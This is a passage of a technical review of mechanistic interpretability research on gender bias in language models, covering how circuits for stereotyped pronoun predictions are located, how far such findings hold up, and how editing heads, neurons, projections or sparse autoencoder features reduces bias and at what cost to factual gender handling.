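Testing a model only on stereotypes can hide damage to its use of factual gender cues. In StereoSet, a model chooses between a stereotypical completion, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one. Setting 50 neurons in Llama to zero lowered the probability of the stereotypical completion from 65.3% to 62.6%. That change wasn't statistically significant, but it would look like a small improvement on a test that contains only stereotypes. The DiFair benchmark also includes sentences with factual gender cues, and the model got worse on these. Setting only ten neurons to zero reduced the average gap between male and female words on those sentences from 45.6 to 40.3 points, while the smaller fall on neutral sentences was not significant.

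### Sharing the last step

Two tasks that require predicting the same word may share their final components even if the model determines gender differently in each. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo is important for predicting a pronoun after gender words, factual nouns, names and stereotypical terms. When Veloso and Schütze converted its output vector directly into scores for words, "she", "her" and "woman" were among the lowest. A neuron like this could affect the choice of "she" after any kind of subject, so its role doesn't show whether the model determines the gender of "nurse" and "woman" in the same place.

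Late components can also carry unrelated signals. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied five search models that score how relevant a document is to a query. They used 118 queries for which gender should be irrelevant and compared male, female and neutral versions of the same documents. In most of the models, a few heads in the last two layers passed on the difference in gender. These heads also attended more to words from the query when a document was relevant, which suggests that they help match documents to queries. Chen and colleagues conclude that several signals meet in these heads, which do not form "a dedicated gender circuit".

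The ablation fits this conclusion less well. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced the score differences overall, but not the largest differences between neutral and gendered documents. In those cases the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?". If the heads carried all of the word-matching signal, ablating them should have reduced these differences too, so some of the signal probably bypasses them.

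### Gender and the indirect-object task

The nearest comparison for reference resolution is the indirect-object task studied by Wang and colleagues, in which a model chooses between "Mary" and "John". Both studies by Hanna and colleagues include this task and a gendered-pronoun task.

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested gender bias in GPT-2 small using stereotyped occupations, with prompts such as "The nurse said that". They report that every pair of tasks had a node IoU of at least 0.25, but edge IoU was often 0.05 to 0.15. Most pairs had cross-task faithfulness near zero. The exceptions they describe are mainly variants of a single task and the large category circuit, which did moderately well on gender bias. They don't list gender bias and the indirect-object task as an exception, and the text gives no figure for that pair.

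The 2025 study replaced the stereotyped occupations with factually gendered subjects, as in "The heroine went home because", and changed "heroine" to "hero" in the corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues count this as a formal task and the indirect-object task as a functional one. The median edge IoU between formal and functional tasks was 0.11, and median faithfulness was the 0.01 or 0.05 given above. These medians cover many task pairs, so they do not give the values for this pair. But when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the gendered-pronoun task was grouped with formal tasks such as verb agreement, and the indirect-object task with functional tasks such as tracking which object is in which box.

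The gendered-pronoun circuit was small, and most other circuits contained a large share of its edges. But circuits for functional tasks generally performed formal tasks badly, so shared edges alone don't show that one circuit can do another's task.

The two studies make it unlikely that GPT-2 small or the five larger models use the same circuit for gendered pronouns and the indirect-object task. They are weaker evidence that the tasks share no important step. One task ends in "she" and the other in "Mary", so a circuit for one task could identify the right person in the other and still score near zero because it lacks the edges that produce the other kind of word. The larger models also completed only 55% to 79% of the indirect-object prompts correctly, compared with at least 98% of the gendered-pronoun prompts.

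The indirect-object task tests name selection, not pronoun resolution, so it can't rule out the overlap between binding and stereotype that Trinley and colleagues' transfer tests suggest. To compare gender bias with pronoun resolution, researchers could search for a circuit on sentences about two women. They could then run that circuit on stereotyped occupations, replacing "nurse" with "mechanic", and measure its faithfulness separately before and after the layers that produce the final word.

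## When a set of components may be called the gender-bias circuit

Measuring how far two circuits overlap assumes that each task has one circuit to compare. The usual evidence is more modest: researchers patch some components and the biased prediction changes. To conclude that these components are the model's gender-bias circuit, they also need five further claims:

1. A small set of components carries most of the effect.
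2. The set reproduces the biased predictions without help from the rest of the model.
3. Searches with other wordings and datasets find the same set.
4. No different set would do as well.
5. The set does little besides producing gender bias.

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) tested several of these claims on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2. They put 320 occupation words into two sentence templates, such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". They scored edges with edge attribution patching, replacing the occupation with the nonsense word "xyz" or with "broadcaster", the word after which the models' predictions were most neutral. For comparison, they studied nationality bias with prompts such as "Afghan people are so".

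They tried two measures of bias:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(P_{\text{male}}(i) - P_{\text{female}}(i)\big) \qquad\qquad L_2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}P_{\text{male}}(i)$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts, and each *P* is the total probability of male or female words among the ten likeliest continuations of prompt *i*. *L*<sub>2</sub> does not include female words, so it falls when probability moves from "him" to either "her" or "the". An edge that helps the model predict pronouns of any gender could therefore look like a bias edge. The prompts also seem to measure a general preference for male words, since GPT-2 small gave male words a higher probability than female words after 293 of the 320 occupations in the "scolded" sentence.

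### How concentrated the effect is

Chandna and colleagues report that *L*<sub>2</sub> fell by more than 90% when they ablated 40% of the top edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, or 60% in GPT-2 large. They conclude that a few edges encode the bias, but it is unclear what the 40% is a share of. If it means 40% of all edges, they ablated about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 small and more than 600,000 in Llama-2. Ablating that many edges at random would probably destroy the preference too, and the results include no such comparison.

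Another of their experiments suggests that the bias is more spread out. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring edges in GPT-2 small, 1.2% of the total, lowered gender bias by 20% to 22%. In GPT-2 large, corrupting the top 1,000 lowered it by only 1% to 3%. The important edges cluster in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 small, but in Llama-2 they occupy 14 of the 32 layers (0 to 11, 30 and 31).

For attention heads, too, the answer depends on the model: small groups sufficed in GPT-2 small, but not in LLaMA or Mistral.

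### Whether the set reproduces the bias

A set of components can carry much of an effect without being able to produce it alone, so researchers measure faithfulness. Chandna and colleagues compared each bias measure in the full model with its value when only the important edges were active. For GPT-2 small, on "scolded" prompts where the model leaned male, *L*<sub>2</sub> differed by 0.04 with "broadcaster" as the replacement and by 0.15 with "xyz". With *L*<sub>1</sub> and "broadcaster", the difference was 1.0, on a scale from −1 to 1.

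The search therefore reproduced the probability of male words much better than the balance between male and female words. The study used *L*<sub>2</sub> from then on because its differences were mostly smaller, but the balance is closer to what people usually mean by gender bias. For Llama-2, the corresponding difference in *L*<sub>2</sub> is 1.06. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this figure is either on another scale or wrong.

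### Whether other prompts lead to the same set

The top edges for the "scolded" and "praised" sentences overlapped substantially. For nationality, adding "As expected," before "Afghan people are so" left little overlap, so similar wording doesn't guarantee similar top edges. The gender comparison is still a mild test, because its two sentences differ in only two words and use the same occupations.

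The highest-scoring edges also raise doubts about whether the searches find anything specific to gender bias. In Llama-2, the same three edges score highest for both gender sentences, whether the model leaned male or female. Two of them connect the last two MLP layers to the output, and the third connects those layers to each other. In GPT-2 large, the edge from the last MLP layer to the output ranks first in every gender and nationality list. Edges like these probably recur because almost any prediction depends on them.

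The set can also change when the bias does not. Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare and found noticeably different top edges afterwards, although they say the bias was unchanged. They show this only for nationality bias, so the gender edges may be more stable.

### How the replacement word changes the result

An invented example makes the effect of the replacement word concrete. Suppose that four components of a model add the following amounts to the gap between the logits of "she" and "he" when each of these words fills the blank in "The ... said that":

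| Component | nurse | man | mechanic | person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype about the job | 3.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Factual gender | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Male default for people named by their job | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Male default for everyone | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total gap | 2.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

We now patch activations from "man" into the "nurse" run, one component at a time. Patching the stereotype component lowers the gap by 3.0, and patching the factual component lowers it by 2.0. The factual component would therefore rank second among the "bias components", although it contributes nothing after "nurse". The job default would appear to work against the effect, because removing it raises the gap by 0.5.

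With "mechanic", only the stereotype component has an effect, and it lowers the gap by 4.5. With "person", the stereotype component lowers the gap by 3.0, the job default raises it by 0.5, and the factual component has no effect. None of the three replacements reveals the male default for everyone, which some people would also call gender bias, but setting the male-default component to zero would.

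A word with neutral predictions, such as "broadcaster", may still carry a stereotype. In the invented model, the gap for "broadcaster" would be zero if a stereotype of 1.0 towards "she" cancelled the two male defaults. Patching from "broadcaster" would then lower the gap for "nurse" by only 2.0, which understates the stereotype about nurses. Of these replacements, "mechanic" is therefore the best for finding stereotype components.

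### Whether a different set would do as well

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits. Their method uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep and sets all other edges to zero. Once it has found one set *R*, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges:

$$\text{loss} = W + a\,S + b\,D + c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e\in R} k_e$$

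Here *W* penalises wrong answers, *S* penalises large sets, and *D* penalises sets whose removal leaves the model able to do the task. In the last term, *k<sub>e</sub>* is close to 1 if the search is likely to keep edge *e*, and *N* is the total number of edges. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* determine how much each penalty counts.

On the indirect-object task, this produced sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges in GPT-2 small. Both gave the right answer every time, but they shared only 96 edges, an IoU of 0.041.

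One of the tasks tests gender agreement: the model has to prefer "herself" to "himself" after "Margaret is describing". The gender comes from a name, and none of the tasks involves occupational stereotypes. Two sets of edges for this task were right 96.0% and 95.3% of the time, but their edge IoU was 0.062. Over 20 searches, the sets averaged 765 edges and 94.4% accuracy, but only 15 edges appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, searches that differed only in their random starting point gave a pair with an IoU of 0.21, and 21 edges appeared in all 20 sets.

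The overlap is low but not negligible, since two random sets of 765 edges in GPT-2 small would have an IoU of about 0.012. The two gender sets also had a node IoU of 0.62. This is weak evidence that they connect the same components in different ways, because they contained 63% and 76% of all nodes, and random selections of that size would have a node IoU of about 0.52.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, a circuit's output is approximately the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of ways to choose 765 edges from GPT-2 small has more than 1,500 digits, so many of these choices must give nearly the same sum, and some of those will share few edges. If the right answer's logit is far enough above the others, the small differences between these sums won't change which answer ranks first.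 The argument is weakest in assuming that contributions add up, because zeroing most of a network can change what the remaining edges carry.

Similar results exist for much simpler networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of small networks trained on logical functions, in which an exhaustive search found several circuits that made no errors.

A set of components that can do a task alone may not be what the full model uses to do it. Chen and colleagues found a set of three edges that gets 86.7% of the indirect-object prompts right. The edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10-7, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of the name it attends to. With the inputs that direct its attention set to zero, the head should attend equally to every word. In a prompt where John gives Mary a drink,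 it would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", and so favour the right answer without identifying who received the drink.

The two larger indirect-object sets don't seem to be independent routes either. Removing one of them from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though nearly all of the other set remained. The model may depend on the 96 edges the sets share, or setting the removed edges to zero may disrupt it.

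The measure a search uses also affects how many alternative circuits it finds. Chen and colleagues ran another method, Edge Pruning, several times on the indirect-object task. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all words, the lowest overlap (IoU) between two of them was 0.34. When only the task's own loss counted, the lowest was 0.06. A search for bias components that compares only "he" and "she" may therefore have many solutions.

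### Searching without corrupted prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make circuit discovery more consistent by removing one source of variation, the corrupted prompt. Their work partly answers the evidence for multiple circuits, though it is not a direct response to it. If searches disagree because they depend on particular prompts, averaging over several wordings should reduce the disagreement.

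For each of 100 prompts per task, they use five paraphrases. "The photographer wished that", for example, becomes "It was the photographer who wished that". The method has three steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's parameters and averages it over the five paraphrases, so that the effects of wording partly cancel.
2. Within each layer, separately for attention heads and MLP components, it finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in these averages.
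3. It scores each component by multiplying two numbers, the agreement between gradients across prompts in that part of the layer and the component's share of the main directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size. Two of the twelve tasks concern gendered pronouns. One pairs the clean prompt "The photographer wished that" with the corrupted prompt "The man wished that". The other pairs "After the long meeting, Ronald said that" with the same sentence with "Amy" in place of "Ronald". They used the corrupted prompts only to evaluate the search, by patching the highest-ranked heads and measuring how much of the difference between the clean and corrupted results remained.

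For occupations in GPT-2 small, the new method's top ten heads removed more of the difference than the top ten from edge attribution patching or its variants. For names, the new method needed 20 to 40 heads to reduce the difference to about a fifth of its original size, compared with 5 to 15 for EAP-IG, the variant that Veloso and Schütze used. In Pythia-160M, EAP-IG did better on both tasks.

The evidence for consistency on the gender tasks is indirect. In the occupation task, gradients for two paraphrases of the same prompt differed only 0.29 times as much as averaged gradients for different prompts. The ratio was 0.27 in the name task, so rewording had a fairly small effect on the input to the search in both. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the selected heads overlap when the search uses different wordings for these tasks. They varied the number of paraphrases, from 2 to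 15, only on the indirect-object task, where the quality of the ranking hardly changed.

Removing the corrupted prompt also removes the contrast that could separate stereotypes from other influences. The gradient reflects everything that could shift the model between "he" and "she" after "The photographer wished that", including general male defaults and parts needed for any pronoun. A search could consistently find these components without finding any that are specific to bias. Consistent results also don't show that the set is unique, because a method can return the same one of many possible sets every time. Zhang and colleagues caution that the directions they find are not guaranteed to mediate the behaviour, and that the choice of paraphrases needs further study.

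### Whether the set does anything else

Chandna and colleagues tested what else the bias edges do by corrupting the top edges and running the models on two unrelated tasks. CoLA requires judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and CoNLL-2003 requires finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The table gives the results for the gender edges.

| Model | Edges corrupted | Sentence | Bias | CoLA | CoNLL-2003 |
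|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 400 | scolded | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| | | praised | −19.9% | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 1,000 | scolded | −2.9% | −6.4% | −0.2% |
| | | praised | −1.2% | −10.0% | −1.2% |
| Llama-2 | 3,000 | scolded | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |
| | | praised | −25.0% | −7.1% | −3.9% |

The gender edges are fairly selective in GPT-2 small, where corrupting them reduced bias by about a fifth and lowered scores on the other tasks by less than 3%. Corrupting one set of nationality edges in the same model lowered the CoLA score by 22.6% and the CoNLL-2003 score by 20.4%. In GPT-2 large, however, corrupting the gender edges harmed CoLA performance more than it reduced bias.

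These losses don't directly measure how specific an edge is to bias. For CoLA, the corrupted values came from sentences in which "XYZ" replaced every noun, and using such values in many kinds of edges could disrupt judgements about grammar. Corrupting the same number of random edges, or of edges important for some other task, would show how much of the loss is specific to the bias edges.

Zhang and colleagues worked from the opposite direction, testing whether components found for other tasks affect gendered pronouns. They restricted the model's internal vectors to directions associated with a chosen set of components and measured how much the right answer's lead grew. In GPT-2 small, two components specialised in subject–verb agreement increased the lead by 2.20 on the occupation task and 0.95 on the name task, compared with 0.53 to 0.80 on the agreement tasks themselves. Nine components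 that mattered across most tasks increased it by 4.51 on the occupation task and by 0.86 to 1.82 on the other eleven tasks. None of the top ten components for the gender tasks was dedicated to those tasks, and Zhang and colleagues infer that GPT-2 small resolves pronouns using components that have other uses.

The results for Pythia-160M weaken that inference. Three agreement components reduced the lead on the occupation task by 1.64, while 22 randomly chosen components increased it by 2.12. The agreement components may help with pronouns only in GPT-2 small, or the test may be unreliable for this task.

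It would not be unusual for bias components to have other functions too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding that about 78% of the important heads in GPT-2 medium are the same for the indirect-object task and a task about the colours of objects.

### The strongest description each claim allows

If researchers have shown only that the effect is concentrated, they can say that a group of components accounts for a specific share of it in a particular model. For example, 400 edges account for about a fifth of the measured bias in GPT-2 small.

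If the group also reproduces the measured preference when the rest of the model is ablated, researchers can call it a sufficient circuit for that preference on those prompts. The edges selected with *L*<sub>2</sub> in GPT-2 small nearly reproduce the probability of male words, but not the balance between male and female words.

A group of components can fairly be called "recurrent" if other searches also find it, as long as the researchers state what they varied. The five heads that three search methods all found in GPT-2 small qualify, although only the method varied.

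The evidence supports "a gender-bias circuit" rather than "the gender-bias circuit". None of these studies has searched for alternative circuits for stereotyped occupations, but the results of that search for "Margaret" and "herself" make a unique set of edges unlikely.

The evidence supports calling these "components that contribute to gender bias". Calling them "gender-bias components" would suggest that bias is their main function, which none of these experiments has established.

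## Reducing the bias by changing the located components

If a group of components contributes to gender bias, changing it should weaken the bias, whether or not bias is its main function. The change can also harm the model's handling of factual gender, its pronoun resolution, or its general language ability. Such harm is a practical concern, and it is also evidence about which abilities share components with the bias. Most studies have measured only one or two of these kinds of harm.

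### Fine-tuning the located heads

In 2023, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* tested whether the heads it had located in GPT-2 small were good places to intervene. Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the balanced version of BUG, a collection of 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In each run, they updated only the chosen components and kept all other weights fixed. They compared fine-tuning the ten heads from each search with fine-tuning the whole model, larger parts of it, and ten random heads that no search had selected. They averaged the results over five runs.

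The bias scores in the table are the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.5 means no preference. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and its gender section isn't limited to occupations. Gender agreement is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the matching pronoun, such as "herself" for a woman. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

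| Components trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Gender agreement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 23.69 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 27.84 |
| Ten heads from causal mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 27.62 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 27.72 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 26.67 |
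| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 34.16 |

The heads found by ACDC and those found by causal mediation analysis have the same scores on every measure, so they count as one result. Two different sets of heads are unlikely to produce identical averages, so either the sets were the same or one row is a copy of the other.

On CrowS-Pairs, training the DiffMask+ heads moved the score about a third of the way to 0.5, and training random heads had no effect. On WinoBias, no set of ten heads produced a significant change, and the random heads did slightly better than the located ones. Training the last four attention layers helped more, but the number of heads can't explain this, since training all twelve layers left the score at 0.63. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets capture different forms of bias, which the model may represent in different components.

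Training random heads raised perplexity about as much as training the located heads, so most of the increase probably comes from training on BUG, regardless of which heads are trained. Chintam and colleagues conclude that training more components does more damage, but training the last four attention layers, which contain 48 heads, gave the lowest perplexity of all the trained versions. Training the located heads lowered accuracy on a broad grammar test from 0.80 to 0.77 or 0.78.

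Gender agreement hardly changed, so this modest reduction in bias did not noticeably harm the model's handling of factual gender. The effect on pronoun resolution is unknown because, for each WinoBias sentence, the researchers only compared the probability of the version with "he" with that of the version with "she". They did not test whom the model took the pronoun to refer to, so a model could reach the ideal score of 0.5 without resolving any pronouns.

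### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Research on factual knowledge gives a reason for caution. Researchers had used a method called causal tracing to locate facts in a model, and had successfully changed those facts by editing the weights there. However, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that these locations did not predict where edits would succeed, as Chintam and colleagues themselves report.

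An edit can change the output by acting at any of many points between the occupation word and the predicted pronoun. Suppose early layers at "nurse" add 2 to the logit of "she" relative to that of "he". Fine-tuning could teach a late head to subtract 2 whenever the subject is a stereotypically female occupation. The bias would no longer appear in the test, but the early layers would still associate "nurse" with "she". The edit's success would show that the late head can influence the pronoun, which activation patching had already shown.

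A failed edit is also weak evidence against a location, because backup heads may take over. A comparison in which editing the located components works better than editing random ones is somewhat more informative, because it shows that the search found components where the behaviour is easier to change.

The result on CrowS-Pairs meets that standard, but it is puzzling. Most of the located heads are in the last four layers, yet training all the heads in those layers left the score at 0.58. Perhaps the gain depends on not training the neighbouring heads. The gain may also be less robust than the average suggests.

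### Switching heads off

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, tried a simpler change. They multiplied the output of every head in BERT by a number *m*, which is 1 when the head works normally and 0 when it is off, and calculated how a measure of bias responds to small changes in *m*:

$$b_h = \frac{\partial\,|\mathrm{SEAT}|}{\partial m_h}$$

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) measures whether the vectors of words such as "doctor" and "emotional" are closer to the vectors of male or female words. A score of zero means no difference. If *b<sub>h</sub>* is positive, turning head *h* down slightly should reduce the bias. *b<sub>h</sub>* was positive for 45 of BERT's 144 heads.

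| Heads switched off | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| Three random heads | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 random heads | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Switching off three of the 45 located heads reduced the bias by about 10% and hardly affected the model otherwise, whereas switching off three random heads had no such effect on bias. Switching off the other 42 as well reduced the bias no further and considerably damaged the model. The score *b<sub>h</sub>* describes the effect of a small change to one head, so it can't reliably predict the effect of switching off all 45 together.

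Yang and colleagues used SEAT both to select the heads and to measure the result, so they also used a measure based on BERT's predictions. It compares how strongly words about topics such as career and family raise the probability of "she" and "he". Switching off the top ten heads lowered the bias for mathematics and the arts from 1.23 to 0.86, but left it at 1.39 for career and family and at about 1 for science and the arts. Switching off all 45 heads raised the bias for career and family to 1.57. They report no comparison with random heads for this measure.

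None of these tests covers factual gender, although Yang and colleagues note that a head linking gendered words to other words may be useful for coreference. They ran GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and found little change in scores after switching off three heads. Accuracy on WNLI, a GLUE task that turns pronoun resolution into a yes-or-no question, went from 55% to 58%, but both scores are too close to guessing to reveal any harm.

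The same scores can also show what bias remains after whole-model debiasing. Yang and colleagues applied them to four BERT models that others had already debiased, each with a different method. All four still contained heads with positive scores. In three of them, some heads that had originally counteracted the bias now increased it.

### Removing only some directions from a head

Instead of switching heads off, Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, removed a few directions from each head's output and kept the rest. The method, called ROBIN, starts with pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in the gender of their pronouns. It ranks heads by how sensitive the pronouns' probability is to each head's attention weights. For each of the top 20 heads, it then collects the differences between the head's outputs on the two versions and finds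 the four directions that account for most of them. If the rows of *V* are these directions, the head's output *x* becomes

$$x' = x - V^{\top}V x$$

In GPT-2 small, this projection removes four of the 64 dimensions of a head's output. The table compares the projection with switching off the 20 heads with the largest average gradients. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the original and swapped pronouns.

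| Model | Gap: unchanged | Gap: heads off | Gap: projection | Perplexity: unchanged | Perplexity: heads off | Perplexity: projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 small | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

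The perplexities of the two BERT models are again pseudo-perplexities, so they can't be compared with the GPT-2 models' perplexities. Projection did much less damage than switching heads off and reduced the gap about as much, except in DistilGPT-2. The different rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads in every model, so most of the difference is probably due to the operation rather than the choice of heads. These heads evidently also carry information used in ordinary prediction.

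However, the gap is a poor measure of bias in a damaged model. If damage lowers the probabilities of "he" and "she" from 40% and 20% to 10% and 5%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, although "he" is still twice as likely as "she". This may explain some of the reduction after switching heads off, especially in DistilGPT-2. The objection is weaker for projection, which disturbs prediction less, but using the ratio of the two probabilities would avoid it.

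Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and test the result, and acknowledges that the method may have specialised in those sentences. On StereoSet, projection did not help consistently, and the preference for stereotypes rose slightly in BERT and both GPT-2 models. We can't tell how much the ranking contributed without a comparison with random heads. The ranking averages sensitivity over both versions of each sentence, so it would also favour heads that help predict pronouns of any gender.

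Projecting out the chosen directions may also remove information that pronoun resolution needs and that has nothing to do with stereotypes. In GPT-2, a head's output at the pronoun differs between the two versions mainly because the model has read "he" in one and "she" in the other. The model needs this information about the pronoun's gender to link "she" to a woman mentioned earlier. The study doesn't test whether the projection removes it.

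A little geometry shows how much factual gender a projection could remove. Suppose a model represents a stereotype along one direction and factual gender along another, with a cosine similarity of *c* between them. After we project out the stereotype direction, the part of the factual direction that remains has length

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

If *c* is 0.5, 87% of the length remains. Dunefsky and Cohan found a similarity of 0.966 between the directions for occupations and pronouns in GPT-Neo, which would leave only about 26%. Their figure concerns names, and no one has measured the similarity for the heads ROBIN changes. Still, the figure shows that a narrow projection can remove most of a signal that researchers want to keep.

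### Editing neurons and weights

Researchers can also change the weights permanently, which adds no computation when the model runs. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) introduces one such method, DAMA. The researchers used causal analysis to locate bias in LLaMA, found it mainly in the middle and upper MLP layers, and applied a projection to those layers' weight matrices. This reduced the bias while maintaining performance on other tasks.

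Prakash and Lee, by contrast, could reverse the pronoun in later LLaMA models by patching the first few MLP layers at the occupation. Both results could be right, since a projection in later layers can block an association that earlier layers added. We therefore can't infer from DAMA's success where the association begins.

*Dual Debiasing*, the successor to DAMA, also requires the projection to preserve factual gender. The more closely the directions for stereotype and factual gender align, the more of the stereotype any projection must leave in place to preserve factual gender.

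Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, distinguished individual gender neurons from general neurons and found that editing even a few general neurons could disrupt a model's overall abilities. Their method therefore selects neurons by combining each one's contribution to the logits with the effect of intervening on it. In five models, it reduced gender bias and preserved general capabilities. However, a model could keep its general capabilities and still become less reliable at predicting "she" after "The woman said that", because few ordinary test questions depend on matching a pronoun to a person's gender.

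### Sparse autoencoders

Because single neurons often mix unrelated concepts, researchers also look for cleaner units to edit. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train to describe a model's activations in such units, called features. It rewrites a vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is how active the feature is, *b* is a constant, and ε(*x*) is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity, so most features are inactive for any given vector. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they interpret a feature after training by reading the texts that activate it most. To ablate a feature, they set *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) to zero and leave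 the rest of the sum unchanged.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used such features to remove a classifier's reliance on gender. The classifier used the internal vectors of either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B to decide whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. The test set contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

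Marks and colleagues first searched for the features that the classifier relied on and found 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. A person then inspected each feature and judged 55 of those in Pythia and 43 of those in Gemma irrelevant to profession. Many of the irrelevant features promoted language associated with women in biographies of women. Marks and colleagues ablated the irrelevant features and, in another version, also retrained the classifier on the original training set.

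The table shows what percentage of the classifier's answers matched the person's profession and what percentage matched their gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time.

| Change | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
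| Irrelevant features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| Same, then classifier retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Neurons most tied to gender ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |

Ablating the chosen features removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender, while ablating the same number of random features had no effect. This is the clearest advantage of located components over random ones in any of these studies. Retraining restored the accuracy Gemma had lost without bringing back the reliance on gender, even though gender still predicted every answer in the training set.

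The neurons did much worse than the features, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using labelled test-style data that the feature method didn't use. The researchers explain that the neurons most tied to gender also helped identify the profession. Veloso and Schütze found similar entanglement in neurons, but features largely avoided it here, in the same models and on the same task.

But the experiment doesn't separate stereotypical gender from factual gender, only gender from profession. A classifier can predict professions well without representing that "she" is female, so the researchers could ablate every gendered feature they found. The same ablation might well stop a language model from continuing "The woman said that" with the correct pronoun. The study also doesn't measure how the ablation affects ordinary text prediction.

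### Removing stereotypes while keeping the gender of names

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether features can separate stereotypes from other knowledge about gender. They gave an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write "Male" or "Female" after each word. Some lists contained names, where gender is relevant, and others contained occupations, where a label can only reflect a stereotype.

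They selected up to 100 features per layer by two methods. Attribution picks features with a large estimated effect on the probability of the label. Correlation picks features whose activity rises or falls with the gender category. They also tried the features that both methods picked, and those that only attribution picked. In each case they set the features to zero at the last token before the answer.

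Attribution features found on names gave the best result for gender. Ablating them raised accuracy on names from 87.3% to 88.0% and lowered the bias on occupations by 6.1%, from 0.686 to 0.644. The bias figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split between "Male" and "Female", averaged over 41 occupations. Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms for stereotypes and for recognising gender are independent.

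A reduction of 6.1% is too small to support much of that conclusion. Most occupations did not change at all, and three account for nearly all of the reduction. The divergence fell by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 each for chief executives and supervisors. Averaged over all 41 occupations, these falls contribute about 0.041 of the total reduction of 0.042. An ablation that leaves most stereotypes in place can easily leave names in place too.

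The effect of ablation also depends on how the model has to answer. When Shan and Mueller asked the model for the label before the word, ablating the attribution or correlation features reduced gender bias but also lowered accuracy on names.

The researchers checked the quality of Gemma's lists by scoring them with another model, GPT-2 large. Ablating gender features raised perplexity by an average of 24% when the features were found on names and 36% when they were found on occupations, although about 98% of the labels were still valid. The largest rise was 70.5%, for attribution features found on occupations. An appendix attributes the 6.1% reduction in bias to these features, but their reduction is only 3.5% in the full results.

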